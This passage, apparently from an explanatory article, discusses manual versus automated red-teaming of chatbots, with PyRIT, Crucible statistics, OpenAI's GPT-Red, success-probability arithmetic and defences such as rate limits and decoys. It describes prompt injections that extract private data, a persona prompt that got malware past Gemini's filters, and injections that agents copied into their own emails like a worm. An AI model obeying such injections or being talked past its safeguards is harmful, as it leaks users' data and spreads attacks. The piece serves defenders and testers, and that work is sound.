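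Microsoft's tests of its Phi-3 models were the kind of work that suited the new tool, PyRIT. Microsoft reports that the red team spent six weeks preparing collections of hundreds of prompts and testing different versions of the models. The team used PyRIT to run these prompts in bulk. It could reuse the same prompts to compare versions, which helped to justify the preparation.

The team still wrote some attacks by hand. In one operation, they used prompt injection to discover hidden functions in an application. They then got the application to write a script that used those functions, and ran the script to extract private data. They couldn't have specified the second step before they had discovered the functions.

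Other tests combined repetition with human judgement. To look for gender bias in an image generator, the team wrote prompts about people such as "a secretary" and "a boss" without giving their gender. It sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand. The team also consulted specialists when neither its own members nor a language model could judge how dangerous a reply was.

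Microsoft's testers changed their methods when the volume of work became too great to handle by hand, as the fit explanation predicts. Any attachment they had to manual work wasn't strong enough to stop them. But this is Microsoft's own account, and it doesn't give figures for how many more weaknesses the team found with PyRIT. Managers may also have pushed the change on reluctant testers.

Few red teams could have built a framework like PyRIT in 2024. By late 2026, a small consultancy can ask a coding agent to write a program for testing one client's chatbot, with the client's rules built in. If professional testers avoid automated tools mainly because the tools fit their work poorly, private programs like this should be spreading quickly, and download counts for garak, PyRIT and Promptfoo would miss most of them.

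## What the gap means for defenders

A company that tests its chatbot only by hand may launch it with weaknesses that take hundreds of attempts to find. How much this matters depends on whether attackers try that many times, and on whether automated testing leads to better defences.

### Why a short test can reassure wrongly

Suppose each attempt on the online shop's chatbot has the same chance, p, of revealing the discount code, and that no attempt affects the next. The chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is

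1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a 0.2% chance of revealing the code, eight attempts, the average for manual effort on Crucible, give a 1.6% chance of getting it. The automated average, 472 attempts, gives a 61% chance. A tester who stopped after eight messages would almost certainly report that the code was safe, but an attacker with a script would probably get it.

| Chance of success per attempt | Chance in 8 attempts | Chance in 472 attempts | Attempts needed for a 95% chance |
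| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 83% | almost 100% | 14 |
| 2% | 15% | almost 100% | 149 |
| 0.2% | 1.6% | 61% | about 1,500 |
| 0.03% | 0.2% | 13% | about 10,000 |

These rates are realistic. On Crucible, Mulla and colleagues found that 28% of attempts succeeded on the easiest challenge, pieceofcake, and 0.03% on the hardest, brig1. Players made 55,201 attempts on brig1, about a quarter of all logged attempts.

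A chatbot can pass a short test and still be vulnerable. By the same formula, one that reveals the code in three attempts out of ten has a 6% chance of passing a test of eight attempts. For longer tests, if all n attempts fail, the tester can be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 3/n. After 472 failures, that limit is 0.6%.

### When attempts affect one another

Real attempts aren't independent, and the formula can be wrong in either direction.

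The calculation overstates the chance of success when a program repeats itself. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that many finds may be the same attack repeated. If a program makes 472 attempts that are all variations on eight ideas, and the variations on each idea succeed or fail together, the chance of success is 1.6%, the same as for eight attempts.

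The formula also gives too high a chance when some targets are much harder than others. In Gray Swan's test of Claude Opus 4.5, single attempts succeeded 4.7% of the time. If every attempt had independently had that chance, attackers would have succeeded 38% of the time with ten attempts and 99% with 100, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. Attackers probably succeeded early in the easy scenarios and kept failing in the hardest ones. Testers therefore can't expect an accurate answer for one scenario if they put an average rate from many into the formula.

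Assuming that every attempt has the same chance of success underestimates the risk when an attacker learns from the replies. Suppose the first attempt has a 0.2% chance, and the attacker learns enough from each reply to raise the next attempt's chance by 0.2 percentage points. Eight attempts would then have a 7% chance of success instead of 1.6%, and 20 attempts would have a 35% chance instead of 4%. OpenAI's experiments with attackers that revised their attacks fit this pattern. Eight messages from a skilled person may therefore reveal more than several hundred from a saved list, although eight is still very few.

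### Whether real attackers automate

Attackers automate attacks on ordinary computer systems. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes attackers using AI agents to plan, build and carry out a mass theft of login details in under six hours. OffSeq's *ARTEX and AI-Powered Red Teaming Tools* (2026) summarises research by Unit 42, a team at the security company Palo Alto Networks. Unit 42 found more than 600 machines on the internet running ARTEX, an AI agent framework for breaking into networks, and more than 1,300 running a similar tool. In these cases, though, attackers are using language models rather than targeting them.

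There is much less evidence about attacks on language models themselves, and most of it involves simple methods. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) described a group that got help from Google's model Gemini by telling it to act as a security expert, a message anyone could type. Another group sent thousands of repetitive prompts, using the model to study known software flaws and test ways to exploit them. The group heavily automated these ordinary requests, but that doesn't show that it automated its jailbreaks.

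Attackers can also write a jailbreak once and reuse it. The same report describes PROMPTSPY, Android malware that sends Gemini a fixed prompt with a harmless persona to get past its safety filters, then uses the model's answers to operate the phone. Google also reported that Xanthorox, an underground service advertised as having its own model, relied on jailbroken commercial ones. Customers of such a service don't need to search for a jailbreak, by hand or with a program.

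The best evidence on prompt injection comes from a search of the public web that Google published in April 2026. Google looked for well-known phrases such as "if you are an AI" in an archive that collects two to three billion pages a month. Gemini then judged the intent of each suspicious passage, and people checked the results. Many of the injections were pranks, attempts to promote a business, or instructions telling AI agents to stay away. A few tried to steal data or delete files, but they were crude, and Google saw little sign of the advanced attacks that researchers had published in 2025. An automated marketing tool had apparently written one of the promotional injections, so at least some prompt injection is automated.

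Google counted 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. It reported only the percentage, so the number of extra pages may be small. Its search also left out most social media and would have missed injections that avoided the familiar phrases. An attacker can test hundreds of versions privately and publish only the one that works. The web page shows only the finished attack, so nobody can tell from it whether a person or a program wrote the failed drafts.

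In November 2026, the Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote that attackers were increasingly moving from basic prompting to groups of autonomous agents. Coker (2026) reports in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* that OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, still ranked prompt injection as the greatest risk to applications built on language models. None of these reports gives the share of attackers who automate their attacks on language models, so there is no good basis for claiming that attackers automate more often than testers do. But attackers have automated other work, and defenders would be unwise to assume that they won't automate these attacks too.

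A popular chatbot can receive thousands of attempts even if nobody automates them. If 1,000 curious people each make eight attempts with a 0.2% chance of success, about 16 attempts will succeed. If only five people try the small shop's chatbot, with the same number of attempts each and the same odds, there is about an 8% chance that any of them will get the code. One attacker with a script would raise the shop's risk far more than the popular service's.

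### What GPT-Red did for OpenAI's models

OpenAI's results are the strongest evidence that automated attacks can improve a defence. The company used GPT-Red to write prompt injections for training GPT-5.6. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that on its hardest test of direct prompt injection, GPT-5.6 Sol failed one sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier. The Hacker News (2026) identifies the earlier model as GPT-5.5.

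In a direct prompt injection, the user writes a message meant to override the rules set by whoever runs the chatbot. For example, a customer might try to talk the shop's chatbot into revealing the code. In an indirect injection, the attacker puts the attack in something the model reads while working for someone else. The table combines results from OpenAI's announcement and its paper.

| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | Result |
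| --- | --- |
| GPT-Red's direct injections | 0.05% succeeded |
| Direct injections that imitate the model's own reasoning | fewer than 10% succeeded, against more than 95% on GPT-5.1 |
| GPT-Red's indirect injections, in a copy of the late-2025 contest | fewer than 4% succeeded |
| Strong attacks and types of task kept out of training | the model resisted between just over 50% and 89% |
| People's attacks from the contest, sent again | none succeeded |

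OpenAI also found that GPT-5.6 kept its general abilities and didn't refuse legitimate requests more often. This matters because a model could resist every attack by refusing to do anything.

GPT-5.6 differs from earlier models in many ways, so GPT-Red may not account for the whole improvement. But OpenAI also ran smaller experiments in which it trained defenders against three kinds of attacker: an ordinary language model instructed to attack, the same kind of model allowed to test its attacks first, and one that learned alongside the defender. Defenders trained against the third kind improved fastest and ended up the most resistant to unfamiliar direct injections. Trained attackers therefore probably caused a good part of the improvement.

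A failure rate of 0.05% is one successful attack in 2,000 attempts. If the attempts were independent, an attacker as good as GPT-Red would have a 21% chance of succeeding at least once in 472 attempts. The real figure could be much lower if the few successes all came from the same scenarios. Still, OpenAI's average doesn't mean that a persistent attacker would always fail.

A filter that catches 99% of attacks is useful against casual attackers. If it cuts the success rate per attempt from 20% to 0.2%, someone who makes eight attempts has a 1.6% chance of succeeding at least once, down from 83%. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about prompt injection, argues that such a filter is "effectively worthless" because an attacker needs only one success. His argument does hold for attackers who make thousands of attempts, unless the defender notices them in time.

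### Attackers the model hasn't met

GPT-5.6 trained on GPT-Red's attacks, so, as expected, it resists GPT-Red well. Its results on attacks that OpenAI kept out of training better indicate how it would handle someone else's. OpenAI ranked a set of GPT-Red's attacks by how often they had worked, trained the model on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. It also held out one dataset from each area of work and all the tasks in which an agent writes code. Across these tests, between 11% and almost half of the attacks succeeded. These attacks were unusually strong, but a serious attacker would also choose strong ones.

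GPT-5.6's perfect score against human attacks is less reassuring than it looks, because people wrote those attacks for older models and couldn't revise them after seeing how GPT-5.6 responded. Nasr and colleagues broke most of the defences they studied by letting attackers adapt. A new contest against GPT-5.6 would be a much better test.

A stronger version of GPT-Red might also do better. GPT-Red trained against models up to GPT-5.5, so it had no chance to learn weaknesses specific to GPT-5.6. OpenAI writes that training its attackers further has kept revealing new threats to existing models. According to *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026), the company disclosed in September 2026 that GPT-Red had found injections that spread like a computer worm. In simulations, agents copied the attack into their own emails and files, where other agents could read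 it.

OpenAI plans to train future models against these attacks, but adding more attacks to a model's training may not help. Zorz reports on research in which training agents on more prompt injections made them easier to hijack. The variety of attacks probably matters more than the number.

Companies can also limit what a successful attack can do. Outside commentators whom Cross cites recommend restricting which agents can write files or send messages. The shop could remove the staff discount code from the chatbot's instructions, so that no attack could make the chatbot leak it, and have its checkout software verify who is staff.

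OpenAI keeps GPT-Red private so that criminals can't use it, and Constantin calls it too effective to release. The precaution is sensible, but it leaves other defenders with weaker tools. A shop that builds its chatbot on GPT-5.6 benefits from the model's training, but it can't use GPT-Red to test its own instructions and permissions. A shop that uses another company's model may get neither benefit. Outsiders also can't check the 0.05% figure. OpenAI could let a trusted body such as UK AISI repeat the test, or run GPT-Red on other companies' applications without handing it over.

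Secrecy doesn't stop others from building an attacker. Training one like GPT-Red takes enormous computing power, but an ordinary model that can test its attacks before using them is quite effective. Developers should therefore treat a clean result from a public scanner as evidence only about that scanner's attacks, because better attackers exist.

### Dividing the work

People and programs are good at different parts of testing. Pavlova's *Automated Red Teaming with GOAT* suggests that human testers explore new areas of risk while automation tests known ones at scale. CSET reached much the same conclusion after DEF CON.

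For the shop, the work could go like this:

1. **A person chooses the goals.** She asks what would hurt the shop or its customers, such as a leaked address or an undeserved refund.
2. **She explores by hand.** She follows up odd replies, including ones unrelated to her goals.
3. **A program varies what she finds.** It rewrites each promising attack, translates it, and adapts it to the chatbot's replies.
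4. **She confirms the finds.** She reads the replies that the judge flagged and a sample of the others, and checks the shop's records where the attack was meant to change something.
5. **A program repeats the successful attacks after every change.** This shows whether a fix works and whether a later update has undone it.

The last step has to continue for as long as the shop uses the chatbot. Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that a company can't solve prompt injection once and then stop working on it.

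The shop can use the 3/n rule to decide how many times to repeat each attack. For a 95% chance of noticing an old attack that works one time in 20, it needs about 60 attempts. With ten old attacks, that makes 600 attempts after each change, which is practical only for a program. Noticing an attack that works one time in 500 would take about 1,500 attempts. The shop may accept fewer attempts for attacks that could leak a discount code than for those that could leak an address.

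One weakness of repeated tests is that developers who see every attack may fix only the chatbot's responses to those exact words. The tester should keep some attacks hidden from the developers, much as OpenAI did, and replace them from time to time. She should also return to exploring by hand whenever the chatbot gains a new ability, such as issuing refunds, because her old attacks weren't written to test it.

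### Questions to ask about a red-team report

Suppose a consultancy tests the shop's chatbot and reports that it sent 1,200 attacks, that the chatbot blocked 99.75% of them, that the three successes were minor, and that no attack revealed the discount code. It recommends launching the chatbot. The shop's owner should ask at least four questions:

- How many attempts did the testers make at each goal, and how many different ideas did they try?
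- Did the attacks adapt to the chatbot's replies?
- How did the testers check the judge?
- What did the test not reach?

The consultancy used 40 saved attacks, each in three wordings, and sent each version ten times. Only six of the 40 asked for the discount code, so 180 attempts tested the shop's main worry. Even if all 180 failed, attacks like these could still succeed up to 1.7% of the time. At that rate, a customer who made 100 similar attempts would have about an 80% chance of getting the code.

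The owner should also ask how many attempts at each goal a reported success rate allows. Pavlova reports a 94% success rate against GPT-4o, counting a goal as achieved if any of up to ten attempts worked. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, the same performance would be a success rate of about 25% per attempt, which sounds much less alarming.

The consultancy answers the second question by saying that its attacks didn't adapt. When the chatbot's refusal confirmed that a code existed, the program sent the next attack on its list without using that information. The test therefore shows how the chatbot responds to attacks based on six old ideas, but very little about what a determined customer could do.

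The third answer is that the judge searched for the exact code, and nobody read the replies in which it found nothing. The shop's own tester spends three hours reading all 180 replies to attacks on the code and finds two in which the chatbot wrote the code with spaces between the letters. The success rate for these attacks is therefore 1.1%, so the consultancy's most important conclusion is wrong.

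The program also never logged in, so it couldn't test refunds or try to see other customers' orders. It sent only single messages and planted no attacks in product reviews or emails. The shop's rate limiter returned an error for the last 300 attempts, and the consultancy counted these as blocked attacks although they never reached the model. Without those attempts, and with the two missed successes counted, the chatbot failed in five of 900 attempts, or 0.6%, which is more than twice the reported rate.

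The consultancy could have written a more useful report in two sentences: "Two of 180 single-message attempts revealed the discount code. We did not test refunds, customer accounts or text planted in reviews." The shop would then have known what to fix and what to test next. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026) calls for reproducible findings and measurable outcomes, so the consultancy should also hand over its log.

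### Detecting and slowing automated attacks

If an attacker needs hundreds of attempts, the shop can try to stop her before she finishes. Dreadnode's rules for sorting Crucible's traffic suggest what to look for. Dreadnode counted a session as automated if it had more than 1,000 messages in total or more than 40 in any minute. Its classifier also relied on how regularly messages arrived and how many internet addresses they came from. An attacker who knows this can slow her program and vary its timing, so the shop should also look for many slightly different versions of a request that the chatbot has refused.

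A limit on messages per minute does little by itself, because at ten a minute, 472 attempts take only 47 minutes. A limit of 50 a day would stretch them over more than nine days, and few honest customers would notice the limit. But an attacker with ten accounts could finish within a day. The Google Threat Intelligence Group's May report describes attackers who register accounts automatically and switch between them to avoid usage limits. A daily limit therefore works better if new accounts are hard to get, for example if only customers with a paid order can use the chatbot freely.

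Defenders can also mislead an attacking program. OffSeq recommends slowing suspicious traffic without announcing it and returning generic errors, so that an AI agent learns nothing from its failures. *‘Context Bombs’ Cut AI Attack Success by Misleading Agents With Fake Targets* (Townsend, 2026) reports tests in which decoys and dead ends cut the success of AI agents' attacks by up to 91% and made each success 23 times as expensive. The shop could similarly give its chatbot a fake discount code. An attacker's program might take the fake code and stop, and the shop would learn of the leak as soon as somebody used the code.

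All these measures can spoil an honest test. They can cause delays and get accounts closed. They can also cause a red-teamer's program to record a generic error as a successful defence, as the consultancy's did, or to report the fake code as a serious leak. These problems are worst for outside researchers working without an invitation, because they can't ask the shop what happened.

The shop can avoid most of this for testers it knows about by giving them an account without limits and a log showing whether the model or another safeguard stopped each attempt. A second, smaller test with the limits switched on would then show how far an ordinary attacker could get before the shop noticed. OpenAI left out such safeguards outside the model when it tested GPT-Red on the copied contest, and it notes that this makes attacks look more successful than they would be in practice. For outside researchers,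 the shop could publish a contact address and offer a test account on request, which would cost it very little.
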